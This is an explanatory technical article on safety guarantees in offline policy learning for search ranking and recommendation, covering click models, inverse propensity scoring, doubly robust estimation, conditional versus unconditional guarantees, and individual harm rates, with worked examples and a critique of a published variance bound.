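# Safety guarantees in offline policy learning, with and without assumptions about user behaviour

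## Why does learning from logged behaviour need assumptions about users?

Offline policy learning, also called off-policy learning, is a family of machine-learning methods that derive a new decision rule, called a policy, from logged data, without trying that policy on users during learning. In a search engine, the policy takes a query and returns an ordered list of results. In a recommender system, it takes what the company knows about a user and returns a list of films, songs or products. The logging policy is the one that was running when the company gathered the data.

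Companies have good reason to learn policies from logged behaviour, because the logs already exist and a poor policy harms no users until it is released. In *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023) warned that a policy learned from clicks can be worse than the policy that produced the log. They offered a method and proved that, with high probability, this will not happen if users click according to a particular formula. In *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024) presented another method, which they describe as safe without any assumption about users.

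### What a click says about relevance

Each log entry records a query, the ranking that the logging policy displayed, and the items the user clicked. A ranking should depend only on relevance, the probability R(d) that item d is relevant to the user's query, but the log does not record this probability.

Search companies traditionally paid experts to judge relevance, often on a five-point scale. *Advancing Neural Click Models for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Hager, 2026) notes that expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, that they may be inappropriate when the documents are someone's private email, and that an outside judge has trouble capturing another person's taste in music or travel. Clicks cost little to collect and come from the actual users.

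Clicks are a poor substitute for labels. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2005) compared clicks with manual judgments in an eye-tracking study and found the clicks "informative but biased". When an item gets no click, the user may have read the title and rejected it, or may never have looked that far down the page. The log entry is the same either way. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) centres on this difficulty. People look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so position bias gives a low-placed item fewer clicks than an equally relevant item above it.

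Clicks can also make irrelevant results look relevant. Users trust the search engine to put good results first, so they click on irrelevant results more readily near the top than further down. This is called trust bias. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019) wrote the first mathematical model of it in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* and fitted it to search logs from Gmail and Google Drive. They estimated that users who looked at a relevant result rarely passed it over, whatever its position, and that most errors were clicks on irrelevant results near the top.

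### What the new policy should maximise

Suppose for a moment that somebody knew R(d) for every item. The utility of a policy π for one query would then be

U(π) = Σ_d w(d) · R(d)

where the sum runs over the items and w(d) is the metric weight, the credit that the policy earns for where it places item d. Averaging over queries gives the utility of the policy as a whole. The best-known choice of weights belongs to a measure named discounted cumulative gain (DCG):

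w(d) = E[ 1 / log₂(rank(d) + 1) ]

The expectation E is needed because a policy may vary its rankings at random. The weight is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth.

If item A has relevance 0.4 and item B has relevance 0.8, a policy that puts A first has utility 1 × 0.4 + 0.63 × 0.8, or about 0.90. Putting B first raises this to about 1.05. The DCG weights, 1 and 0.63, are fixed and do not depend on user behaviour, so relevance is the only unknown in the formula.

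Other weights make the target itself depend on user behaviour. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (Oosterhuis, 2022) sets the weight of each position to the probability that a user would click a relevant item there. Utility then equals the expected number of clicks on relevant items. This is easier to interpret than DCG, but computing it requires knowing how users' clicks depend on position.

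### Two formulas for a click

To get from clicks to relevance, somebody has to write down how clicks come about. A click model does this: it gives the probability of a click from an item's relevance and its position. The simplest one in common use is the position-based model,

P(click on d at position k) = aₖ · R(d)

where aₖ is the probability that a user examines position k. In this model a user clicks when, and only when, they have examined the item and it is relevant to them. Examination depends on the position alone. It makes no difference what the item looks like, or what stands above it.

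The trust-bias model adds a term:

P(click on d at position k) = aₖ · R(d) + bₖ

bₖ is the chance that a completely irrelevant item gets a click at position k, and aₖ is how much full relevance adds to that chance. Both numbers, and their sum, lie between 0 and 1. Setting every bₖ to zero gives the position-based model. Setting aₖ and bₖ to zero below some cutoff describes a page that displays only the top few results. Oosterhuis used the following values to simulate a five-result page. They draw on the estimates by Agarwal and colleagues.

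| Position | Click chance if irrelevant (bₖ) | Added by full relevance (aₖ) | Click chance if fully relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The top position gets the most clicks, but clicks there are the least informative, because users still click an irrelevant item in first place 65% of the time. Whether real users fit either model is an empirical question, but the methods below assume that one of the two holds.

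### Weighting clicks by exposure

We return to A and B and assume the position-based model with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.4. The logging policy always puts A first. After 1,000 searches, A has about 400 clicks and B has about 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 320. A policy that learned from raw clicks would keep A on top.

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) corrects the count by dividing each click by the item's exposure. Exposure, written ρ₀(d) for the logging policy, is the expected chance that a user examines the item: the average of aₖ over the positions in which the policy displays it. In this log the order never changes, so the exposures are simply 1 for A and 0.4 for B. A click on A counts once and a click on B counts 2.5 times. The weighted totals are 400 and 800 out of 1,000 searches, which gives back the true relevances of 0.4 and 0.8. For any new policy, with N log entries, the estimate of utility is

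Û(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_d [ w(d) / ρ₀(d) ] · cᵢ(d)

where cᵢ(d) is 1 if the user clicked item d in entry i and 0 otherwise. Learning then means searching for the policy with the highest estimate.

Joachims and colleagues applied this estimator to ranking from clicks and proved it unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible logs equals the true utility. If the position-based model holds, the expected click rate of item d is ρ₀(d) · R(d), so dividing by ρ₀(d) leaves R(d). Every relevant item must also have some exposure, because weighting clicks cannot correct for an item that nobody had a chance to see. The proof therefore relies on the click model both for the click-rate formula and for the numbers aₖ that make up ρ₀(d).

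How much hangs on those numbers is plain from the same log. B's 320 clicks fit a relevance of 0.8 if users examine the second position 40% of the time. They fit a relevance of 0.4 equally well, if users examine it 80% of the time. Should users examine it every time, B's relevance is 0.32 and A really does belong on top. All these worlds produce the same log. Hager puts the point generally: when every document stays in one fixed place throughout the log, there is no end of pairings of position bias with relevance that fit the clicks equally well. This is why learning from logged behaviour needs an assumption about users. The correct order of two results turns on a fact about people's attention, and a log with a fixed order does not contain it. Engineers supply the missing numbers by swapping results in a small experiment, or by fitting a click model to logs with enough natural variation. (With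 enough randomness in the logging they can also weight whole rankings instead of single clicks, at a steep price in variance.)

Dividing by aₖ no longer works when there is trust bias. With the values in the table, A in first place gets a click with probability 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.65 = 0.79, and B in second place with probability 0.53 × 0.8 + 0.26 = 0.68. Dividing by aₖ gives about 2.3 for A and 1.3 for B, which are impossible as probabilities and in the wrong order. No other weights would fix this, because multiplying a click rate by a constant cannot remove an added term. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proves this and proposes subtracting bₖ before dividing. For A that gives (0.79 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.4, and the same steps give 0.8 for B. This correction needs two numbers about users, aₖ and bₖ, for every position.

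### Starting from a prediction

IPS treats an item without clicks as worthless, even when the logging policy hardly ever displayed it. The doubly robust estimator starts from a prediction instead. A separate model predicts the relevance R̂(d) of each item from its features, such as how well its text matches the query. Those predictions give a first estimate of utility. The estimator then compares the clicks in the log with the clicks that the predictions imply, and adds the difference, weighted as in IPS:

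Û_DR(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_d w(d) · { R̂(d) + [ cᵢ(d) − aₖ · R̂(d) − bₖ ] / ρ₀(d) }

where k is the position of item d in entry i. If the predictions are good, the part in square brackets is small on average, and the large weights have less to multiply.

Oosterhuis introduced this version for rankings. It uses the click model in more places than IPS does. The click model supplies both the predicted click rate aₖ · R̂(d) + bₖ and the exposure. Oosterhuis's set-up also uses it in the metric weights and in training the model that predicts relevance, because that model learns from the same clicks.

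The name invites a misunderstanding. "Doubly robust" suggests that a good prediction can make up for a bad click model, and it cannot. Oosterhuis's theorem requires the numbers aₖ and bₖ to be right in every case. Given that, the estimate is unbiased if, for each item, either the prediction is correct or the exposure is. (Exposure can be wrong for reasons unrelated to users: an engineer may have misjudged how often the logging policy placed an item where, or may have put a floor under small exposures to avoid huge weights.)

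A wrong assumption about how often users examine a position can make a correct prediction worse. Suppose B's predicted relevance is correct at 0.8, but the engineer assumes that users examine the second position 50% of the time when the true rate is 40%. The predicted click rate is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, while the logged rate is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The estimator treats the gap of −0.08 as a prediction error, divides it by 0.5, and lowers B's relevance from 0.8 to 0.64. IPS with the same wrong assumption also gives 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64.

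### Two ways for an estimate to fail

A wrong model of users biases the estimate, making it wrong on average. Estimates can also fail because of variance. Even if the model is perfect, an estimate from a short log can be wrong because chance affects who clicked. Gupta and colleagues (2024) name both problems as limits of learning from clicks.

Low exposure greatly increases the variance of IPS. In the variance formula that Gupta and colleagues gave in 2023, each item's contribution grows with the inverse square of its exposure. For example, if an item has a relevance of 0.8 and users examine its position once in a hundred searches, IPS counts each click on it 100 times. From a log of 100 searches, its estimated relevance is then 0 with no clicks, 1 with one click and 2 with two. A policy that learns from such estimates will promote some items and demote others by chance.

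More data reduces the random error in an IPS estimate, but not the error from a wrong click model. For item B in the example, the typical random error is about 0.12 after 100 searches and 0.012 after 10,000. If the engineer assumes an examination rate of 50% when the true rate is 40%, the estimate centres on 0.64 however many searches are logged. After a million searches, the random error is only about 0.001, so the estimate looks very precise but is still off by 0.16.

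Oosterhuis's simulations show both failures. Oosterhuis took queries, documents and expert labels from three commercial search datasets, generated clicks with the trust-bias model, and scored each policy by expected clicks on relevant items. On the Yahoo dataset, with five results per page, the logging policy scored 1.483, and a policy trained on the true labels scored 1.628. Even with the correct click model, IPS reached only 1.552 after a million displayed rankings and 1.590 after a billion. The doubly robust estimator reached 1.602 after a million. With short logs, a learned policy can do worse than the logging policy. On the Istella dataset, with 10,000 displayed rankings and click-model parameters estimated from the log, a policy trained on predicted relevance alone averaged 1.662, below the logging policy's 1.691.

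These failures went away as the log grew, so variance probably caused them. By contrast, learning from uncorrected clicks barely improved with more data, scoring 1.498 on Yahoo after a million rankings and 1.500 after a billion. Oosterhuis also gave the estimators a deliberately wrong click model, in which users treat all five positions alike. Every method performed much worse than it had with the right model, though the doubly robust estimator beat IPS.

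More data can, however, improve estimates of a click model's parameters, aₖ and bₖ, if the log shows items in enough different positions. In Oosterhuis's main simulations, estimating them from clicks made almost no difference to performance: with a billion rankings on Yahoo, the doubly robust estimator scored 1.623 with either the true or the estimated values. But the simulated users followed the trust-bias formula exactly. If real users follow some other pattern, a larger log makes the parameter estimates more precise but doesn't correct the formula.

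## What does a safety guarantee promise, and when is it unconditional?

In the doctoral thesis *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, which includes the 2023 and 2024 ranking papers, Gupta (2025) asks whether a method can ensure that a new policy "is at least as good as the production policy". The thesis uses "safe" only in this sense, so a new policy that puts a quack remedy at the top of a health search can still count as safe if the production policy does the same.

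Nobody can prove or test "at least as good" before fixing what to compare, on which measure, and how large a shortfall to tolerate. Deployment safety is the property that a newly released policy is not worse than the trusted baseline by more than a stated margin, on a stated measure. For a new policy π, a baseline π₀, a measure U and a margin Δ, this means

U(π) ≥ U(π₀) − Δ

A method that learns from a random log cannot ensure this every time, so a guarantee usually adds a probability:

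P[ U(π) ≥ U(π₀) − Δ ] ≥ 1 − δ

*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) gives the same formula for sequential decisions, with ζ as the margin.

### The choices behind "at least as good"

In the ranking papers, the baseline is the logging policy. Gupta and colleagues (2024) simulated one by training a ranker on expert labels for 3% of the training queries. They assumed it was safe because a ranker like it would be serving live traffic. This presumes that the rankers companies deploy are safe, which the formula does not test. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, simulated a film recommender with logging policies that ranged from nearly optimal to worse than choosing films at random, so a new policy could beat the worst of them and still be terrible.

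Which of two policies is better can depend on the measure. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) compared clicks per visit with clicks per visitor. Suppose that 100 people visit a website once each under the old policy and click 50 times in all, while under the new policy they visit four times each and click 100 times in all. Clicks per visit halve, from 0.5 to 0.25, but clicks per visitor double, from 0.5 to 1. In data from two banks' websites, Theocharous and colleagues found that a policy trained on immediate clicks did best per visit and one trained on long-run clicks did best per visitor. The measure in a proof can also differ from the one in the experiments. Gupta and colleagues (2024) aimed to optimise expected clicks but reported a version of DCG computed from expert labels.

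Kiyohara and colleagues required the new policy's value to exceed 95% of the logging policy's average reward. They gave the recommender 800 familiar films and 200 new ones that the logging policy could not recommend. Existing methods often fell far below this threshold. A method that checked the threshold during training almost always met it but hardly ever recommended a new film.

The losses a margin permits also compound if each release becomes the baseline for the next. After ten releases that each lose the permitted 5%, the policy has 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the original policy's value, even though each release met the definition of safety. Keeping the original policy as the baseline prevents this.

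The probability δ applies to the procedure that produces the policy. With δ = 5%, at most 5% of logs of this kind would lead to a policy that loses more than the margin. Once the policy exists, its true utility is fixed, and it either meets the margin or misses it. This is why Theocharous and colleagues call "a policy is safe" a "statement about our belief" given the data.

The strength of a guarantee depends on the δ a paper used. In their main comparison, Gupta and colleagues (2024) ran their click-model method with δ = 0.95. Their theorem then gives a lower bound on utility that holds with a probability of at least 5%, which is almost no guarantee. In the simulations, the policies still matched the logging policy's performance within about 500 queries, but this does not follow from the theorem.

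δ normally covers a single release. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, presented an algorithm that returns a policy below a chosen performance level with probability at most δ, and then ran it repeatedly. For k rounds the published paper gave an overall bound of 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. At δ = 5%, ten rounds bring the bound to 50%. Independent rounds would give 40%, but the rounds share training data, and Thomas notes that nobody had shown the smaller figure to hold.

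A smaller margin Δ or a smaller failure probability δ requires more data, but the margin has the larger effect. For sequential decisions, *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) requires the log to contain every action in every situation at least a certain number of times. That number grows with 1/Δ², so halving the margin quadruples it. It grows only logarithmically with 1/δ. With ten situations and two actions, cutting δ from 5% to 1% raises it by about 12%.

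Keeping the old policy meets any of these guarantees, because its loss is zero. A safety guarantee therefore does not imply any improvement.

### The same sentence with and without a model of users

Let u stand for a population of users. The population determines which clicks enter the log, and so which policy the method learns. It also determines how much utility each policy really has. Let M be a model of users, such as the position-based model with particular values of aₖ. The assumption-dependent guarantee is then

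For every population u that fits M: P_u[ U_u(π₀) − U_u(π) > Δ ] ≤ δ

and the unconditional guarantee is

For every population u: P_u[ U_u(π₀) − U_u(π) > Δ ] ≤ δ

Only the range of "every" has changed. The baseline, measure, margin and probability are the same in both. Gupta and colleagues (2024) use the words "conditional" and "unconditional" for this distinction. (Their theorem for PRPO, the method they present as unconditionally safe, contains no δ, because it limits how far the ranking can change.)

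The worst possible effect of swapping items A and B depends heavily on the range. The logging policy always put A first, and in a long log users clicked A in 40% of searches and B in 32%. The new policy puts B first. With DCG weights, this swap changes utility by 0.37 × (R(B) − R(A)). The table gives its worst possible effect for three ranges, with a₁ = 1 in the first two rows.

| Populations covered | Relevances that fit the log | Worst effect of the swap |
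|---|---|---|
| Position-based model, a₂ = 0.4 | R(A) = 0.4, R(B) = 0.8 | Gain of 0.15 |
| Position-based model, a₂ unknown | R(A) = 0.4, R(B) from 0.32 to 1 | Loss of 0.03 |
| Any behaviour at all | Both anywhere from 0 to 1 | Loss of 0.37 |

With a margin of 0.05, the swap is safe for every population in the first two rows but unsafe for some in the third. With a margin of zero, no swap is safe for every population in the third row, because some conceivable population prefers the old order. An unconditional guarantee implies the assumption-dependent one with the same Δ and δ, so it is stronger and permits fewer changes.

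Work on sequential decisions states the range openly. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* looks for the policy with the best estimated performance, subject to the condition

for all M in Ξ: ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ

In this formula, M is a model of the whole environment, Ξ is the set of models that the method admits, ρ is performance and π_b is the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) gives a short proof that such a condition protects the method's user. The method picks the policy with the best worst-case advantage over the baseline. The baseline is itself a candidate, with an advantage of zero in every model, so the chosen policy performs at least as well as the baseline in every model in the set. This includes the true environment if it is in the set, but the proof does not cover environments outside it. The same paper describes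 a case in which the method can return the baseline, with a performance of 1, although a policy with a performance of 1 + 2ε exists.

### What a false assumption costs

An assumption-dependent guarantee limits the probability of failure given that M is true. A company about to release a policy cares about the probability of failure overall. If q is the probability that M is false, then

P(failure) = P(failure | M true) · (1 − q) + P(failure | M false) · q ≤ δ(1 − q) + q ≤ δ + q

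*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this decomposition to scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. It argues that when an expert calculates a one in a billion probability of disaster, the figure is the probability given that the calculation is sound. The paper supposes a one in a thousand chance that the expert's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure.

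In policy learning δ is far larger, but so is the doubt about the model. Take δ = 5% and a 20% chance that M is false. If the guarantee gives no protection at all when M is false, the bound is

0.05 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.24

or 24%. The shorter formula δ + q gives 25%. This is a ceiling, since a policy learned under a false model may turn out fine. If half of them did, the figure would be 14%, but the guarantee provides no grounds for assuming so.

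Collecting enough data to cut δ from 5% to 1%, with the same margin, lowers the bound only from 24% to 20.8%. Halving the doubt about M lowers it to 14.5%. A company in this position should therefore focus on testing the model of users.

δ comes from a theorem, whereas q is a judgement about which people can reasonably disagree. Every click model is inexact, so q should be the chance that M is wrong by more than the margin allows. Ord and colleagues ask whether a model is adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features with the required precision. For example, if users examine second place 45% of the time instead of the assumed 40%, B's relevance is 0.71 instead of 0.8, and B still belongs above A. The order changes only if the true rate is above 80%.

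Over repeated releases, each new log adds another chance of an unlucky sample, so δ counts once per release, but q counts only once because a false model stays false. Over ten releases with δ = 5% and q = 20%, the bound on the chance of at least one failure is 0.8 × (10 × 5%) + 20%, or 60%.

A guarantee can also fail because its proof is wrong. The *Soft-SPIBB* algorithms may depart from the baseline by an amount that depends on how uncertain the data are. Their inventors claimed that they were provably safe, and two later papers repeated the claim. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) showed that they are not. Such errors also belong in q, and they can affect guarantees that assume nothing about users.

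### What a guarantee can assume

The assumptions behind a guarantee fall under six headings.

| Subject | Example of an assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| User behaviour | Examination depends only on position | A striking picture draws users to fifth place |
| Logging | The log shows the ranking each user saw | A software fault records a different order |
| Statistical sampling | Log entries are independent draws | One person makes hundreds of the searches |
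| Stability over time | Next month's users resemble last month's | An election changes what people search for |
| Baseline | The production policy is acceptable | Nobody ever tested it |
| Measure | DCG captures what matters | Users find results quickly but stop returning |

In the ranking literature, "unconditional" refers only to the first row, and the other five rows need separate arguments. The first two rows overlap slightly because a learning method cannot distinguish a wrongly recorded click from unusual user behaviour. A guarantee that holds for any pattern of clicks therefore covers both, but it does not cover errors in the record of what the logging policy displayed.

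Neighbouring fields use similar terms with similar limits. Theocharous and colleagues call an algorithm safe if it assumes only that the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process, which means roughly that the environment has a state, possibly hidden, and fixed rules for how that state changes. They call it semi-safe if it would be safe but for one "false but reasonable assumption", such as that an average of weighted returns follows a normal distribution. Even a safe algorithm therefore assumes fixed rules, and they write that this usual assumption of stability often fails in marketing, where trends and seasonal effects are always present.

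How much a false assumption matters has to be worked out case by case. Theocharous and colleagues drew samples from a skewed distribution and computed lower bounds that should fail at most 5% of the time. A bound that made no false assumption never failed in 100,000 trials, because it was much too cautious. The bound that assumed a normal distribution was also cautious with small samples, but its error rate approached 5% as the samples grew. The false assumption of normality did little damage, unlike a badly wrong value of a₂.

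"Distribution-free" is another label of this kind. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) offers a guarantee for deciding whom to treat that needs no model of how people respond. It still requires that the new person comes from the same population as the people in the data, that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and that nothing unrecorded influenced both who received the treatment and how they fared. A randomised experiment meets the last condition by design, but with observational data researchers have to argue for it. They must also estimate how likely each person was to get the treatment, so the guarantee is no longer exact and holds only approximately, in large samples.

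### Safe on average, harmful to some

In the ranking papers, the relevance R(d) is an average over everyone who enters a query, and the utility U(π) then averages over queries, weighted by how often people enter them. U(π) can therefore increase even when results get worse for rare queries, or for a minority of the people who enter the same query.

Suppose 60% of the people who search for "mercury" want the planet and 40% want the metal. The old policy puts the metal first and the planet second, for a DCG of 0.4 + 0.63 × 0.6 = 0.78. The new policy reverses them and gets 0.6 + 0.63 × 0.4 = 0.85. The new policy passes any test of average safety, even with a margin of zero, but the 40% who want the metal now find it one place lower.

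Jin and Egami use the same proportions in a medical setting, with a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. Maximising the average means treating everybody. They define harm by comparing two outcomes for the same person: Y(new), the outcome under the new policy, and Y(old), the outcome that this person would have had without it. The harm is called counterfactual because one of the two never happens. Average safety concerns the mean of Y(new) − Y(old). The harm rate is the probability that this difference is negative, and Jin and Egami require

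P[ Y(new) < Y(old) ] ≤ α

If α is 5%, the expected number of people harmed among 1,000 is at most 50. A policy can pass the average test and fail this one, because the mean difference can be positive even when a large share of the individual differences are negative.

A policy can sometimes be made safer with only a small loss in total outcome. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example of four patients who face a choice between surgery and medication at two points in time. Surgery for everyone at both points has the highest total outcome, 30, but the harm rate is one half, meaning that in half of the cases the patient would have done better on medication. With surgery at the first point only, the total is 29 and the harm rate falls to a quarter.

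Li and colleagues also learned treatment policies from the records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, measuring harm against one fixed reference treatment. A policy trained only on outcomes scored 6.06, with an estimated harm rate of 27%. Adding a penalty for harm lowered the score to 5.32 and the harm rate to 12%, and a heavier penalty lowered them to 5.10 and 6.5%. The historical treatment decisions scored 3.35, with a harm rate of 38%. A new policy could therefore have had a much lower score and a much higher harm rate than the best available policy and still have passed as safe relative to past practice.

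Measuring individual harm is harder than measuring an average effect, even with a perfect experiment. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, discuss a much-debated example by Mueller and Pearl, in which a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. It saves 28% of women and kills none, but it saves 49% of men and kills another 21%, who would otherwise have lived. A randomised trial that compares death rates would find the same benefit in both groups. Mueller and Pearl could distinguish the two cases only because their example includes a second, non-experimental dataset, and Scauda and colleagues note that real data are rarely enough to do this.

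A search company has the same problem when it compares two rankers by assigning users to them at random. Let p₀ be the share of users whom the old ranker satisfies and p₁ the share whom the new one satisfies. The comparison reveals both shares but never how one user would have fared with each ranker on the same occasion. All it establishes about the harm rate is

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ harm rate ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

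With p₀ = 60% and p₁ = 70%, the harm rate can be anything from 0 to 30%. The new ranker may have helped 10% of users and harmed none, or helped 40% and harmed 30%. A larger experiment would estimate p₀ and p₁ more precisely, but we still couldn't tell these cases apart.

Researchers handle this gap by adding an assumption or planning for the worst case. Li and colleagues assume a particular statistical link between a person's two outcomes, including a correlation that no data can reveal, and recommend trying several values for it. Scauda and colleagues divide the average gain from a change by the largest harm rate consistent with the data. In one of their examples, changing treatment raises the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The average gain is 50 points in the first group and 40 in the second, but the change could harm up to 15% of the first group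 and up to 5% of the second. The ratios are 3.3 and 8, so the second group should change first.

The unconditional formula needs no model of users and covers every population, but it does not guarantee anything for individuals, because U_u is still an average within each population. A strict limit on how far items can move in the ranking does give individuals some protection, because it holds for any relevance values, including those of a single person. It caps how much each person searching for "mercury" can lose, but not how many of them lose.

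## How does a guarantee based on a click model work?

A policy can look best on logged data by luck. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) proposed choosing the policy with the highest lower confidence bound, a value that the policy's true utility very probably exceeds. Gupta and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to rankings, using a click model to make it workable.

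### Scoring policies cautiously

Suppose two new policies have the same estimated utility. One resembles the logging policy, so the log contains plenty of data about it. The other mostly displays rankings that users seldom saw, so its estimate depends mostly on a few log entries with very large weights and is more likely to be far too high. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore subtract from each estimate a penalty that grows with its variance.

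They weight whole rankings. If the logging policy displayed a ranking with probability p, and the new policy would display it with probability π, the reward in that log entry counts π/p times. They cap this ratio at a number M, which can only make a new policy look worse. Restated for rewards between 0 and 1 (the paper uses losses), they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy in the class at once,

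U(π) ≥ Û_M(π) − √( 18 · V(π) · Q / N ) − 15 · M · Q / (N − 1)

V(π) is the sample variance of the weighted rewards. Q is ln(10 · C / δ), where C measures the capacity of the policy class, which is roughly the number of policies in it that can be told apart on a log of this size.

The constants make this bound useless for short logs. With 400 entries, M = 10 and δ = 5%, the last term alone is about 2, even for a class with a single policy, and utility never exceeds 1. For training, Swaminathan and Joachims maximise something simpler:

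Û_M(π) − λ · √( V(π) / N )

λ is chosen on validation data. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) presents both the bound and the objective, and the capacity of the class appears only in the bound.

Importance weighting over whole rankings doesn't need a click model, because the reward is whatever users did with the ranking they saw. But 20 candidate documents can fill five places in 1.86 million ways, so a logging policy that varies its rankings gives most of them a tiny probability, and the importance weights become very large.

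### Comparing policies by exposure

Gupta and colleagues went back to weighting single items by exposure. They set the metric weight w(d) equal to ρ(d), the item's exposure under the new policy, so utility is the expected number of clicks. In the position-based model, all rankings of the same length share out the same total exposure, Z = a₁ + … + a_K. Dividing by Z gives the normalised exposure ρ′(d), which is the item's share of the total. The distance of a new policy from the logging policy is then

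D(π) = E_q [ Σ_d ρ′(d)² / ρ₀′(d) ]

The paper calls this an exposure-based Rényi divergence. It equals 1 when the two policies spread exposure identically, and is larger otherwise.

In the paper's simulations, users examine position k with probability 1/k². Swapping the first two results of a five-result page then gives D = 2.92, while swapping the last two gives D = 1.01. A comparison of whole rankings would treat each swap as producing an entirely new ranking. For items A and B from the earlier example, with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.4, putting B first gives D = 1.9.

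### Where the click model enters the proof

Let X be the sum over items of [ρ(d)/ρ₀(d)] · c(d), which is the amount one log entry adds to the IPS estimate. The table shows the steps of the proof for one query.

| Step | Reason | Does it need the click model? |
|---|---|---|
| E[X] = U(π) | The click rate of d is ρ₀(d) · R(d) | Yes |
| Var[X] = Σ_d Var[ (ρ(d)/ρ₀(d)) · c(d) ] | Users examine different items independently | Yes, and it needs more than the click formula |
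| ≤ Σ_d (ρ(d)/ρ₀(d))² · E[c(d)²] | A variance never exceeds the mean square | No |
| = Σ_d (ρ(d)/ρ₀(d))² · E[c(d)] | A click is either 0 or 1 | No |
| = Σ_d (ρ(d)²/ρ₀(d)) · R(d) | The click rate of d is ρ₀(d) · R(d) | Yes |
| ≤ Σ_d ρ(d)²/ρ₀(d) | Relevance is at most 1 | No |
| = Z · Σ_d ρ′(d)²/ρ₀′(d) | Every ranking has the same total exposure | Yes |

Averaging over queries and dividing by the number of log entries gives

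Var[Û(π)] ≤ (Z/N) · D(π)

The numbers aₖ in every ρ(d) and ρ₀(d) also come from the click model, so even the lines marked "No" describe real exposure only if those numbers are right.

Gupta and colleagues derive independence from the assumption that examination depends only on rank, but this step is doubtful. The click formula gives the chance that a user examines each position, but doesn't specify whether the same users examine several. If some people read the whole page and others stop at the first result, clicks on different items tend to occur together, and the variance of the sum exceeds the sum of the variances. However clicks depend on each other, the variance is at most (K · Z/N) · D(π), because with at most K clicks per page, the square of the sum is at most K times the sum of the squares. For five results, using this bound makes the penalty √5, or about 2.2, times as large.

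### From the variance to a guarantee

Cantelli's inequality limits how often any estimate overshoots its own mean. The probability of overshooting by t or more is at most Var/(Var + t²), whatever the distribution. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the published guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ,

U(π) ≥ Û(π) − √( (Z/N) · ((1 − δ)/δ) · D(π) )

The method trains a ranker to maximise the right-hand side.

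With 1,000 searches and δ = 5%, putting B first has an estimated utility of 0.96 and a penalty of 0.22, for a score of 0.74. Keeping A first has an estimated utility of 0.72 and a penalty of 0.16, for a score of 0.56, so the method puts B first. With the same click rates but only 50 searches, the penalties rise to 1.01 for putting B first and 0.73 for keeping A first, so the method keeps A first.

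If the click model is wrong and users always look at second place, either order earns 0.72 clicks per search. Yet after a million searches, the penalty is almost zero and the formula gives a lower bound of 0.95 for the new order. In simulations with deliberately misleading clicks, a later version of the method also performed worse as the log grew.

Even when the model is right, a lower bound on the new policy's utility is not yet a comparison with the old one. The connection is that the logging policy is itself a candidate, with D = 1. If the bound holds for the policy that the method chooses, that policy's true utility is at least the logging policy's score:

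U(π) ≥ Û(π₀) − √( (Z/N) · (1 − δ)/δ )

The margin Δ is therefore this last penalty, plus any amount by which the log underestimates the logging policy's performance. It shrinks as the log grows but never reaches zero. Gupta and colleagues write that, with high confidence, models trained this way are "guaranteed to never deteriorate the user experience". The theorem supports a weaker claim because it allows for the margin Δ, which can be large.

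Much of the margin comes from bounding each policy's utility separately. An IPS estimate of the difference between the two policies' utilities uses the weights ρ(d) − ρ₀(d), and the same steps give D(π) − 1 in place of D(π). This new term is zero for the logging policy, so keeping that policy would carry no penalty.

### The missing term

The published variance bound is too small. An estimate varies partly because clicks are random and partly because the log contains a random selection of queries. If it happens to contain many queries with good results, every policy looks better than it is. The 2023 proof counted only the randomness within queries. In the 2025 thesis, Gupta notes that the paper had "overlooked an additional constant term", and corrects the bound to

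Var[Û(π)] ≤ (Z/N) · D(π) + 1/N

The guarantee then loses a further √( (1/N) · (1 − δ)/δ ). This amount is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which one the method chooses, and the experimental results stand. What changes is how much utility the theorem guarantees. (The thesis also gives a slightly tighter form, with both terms under one square root.)

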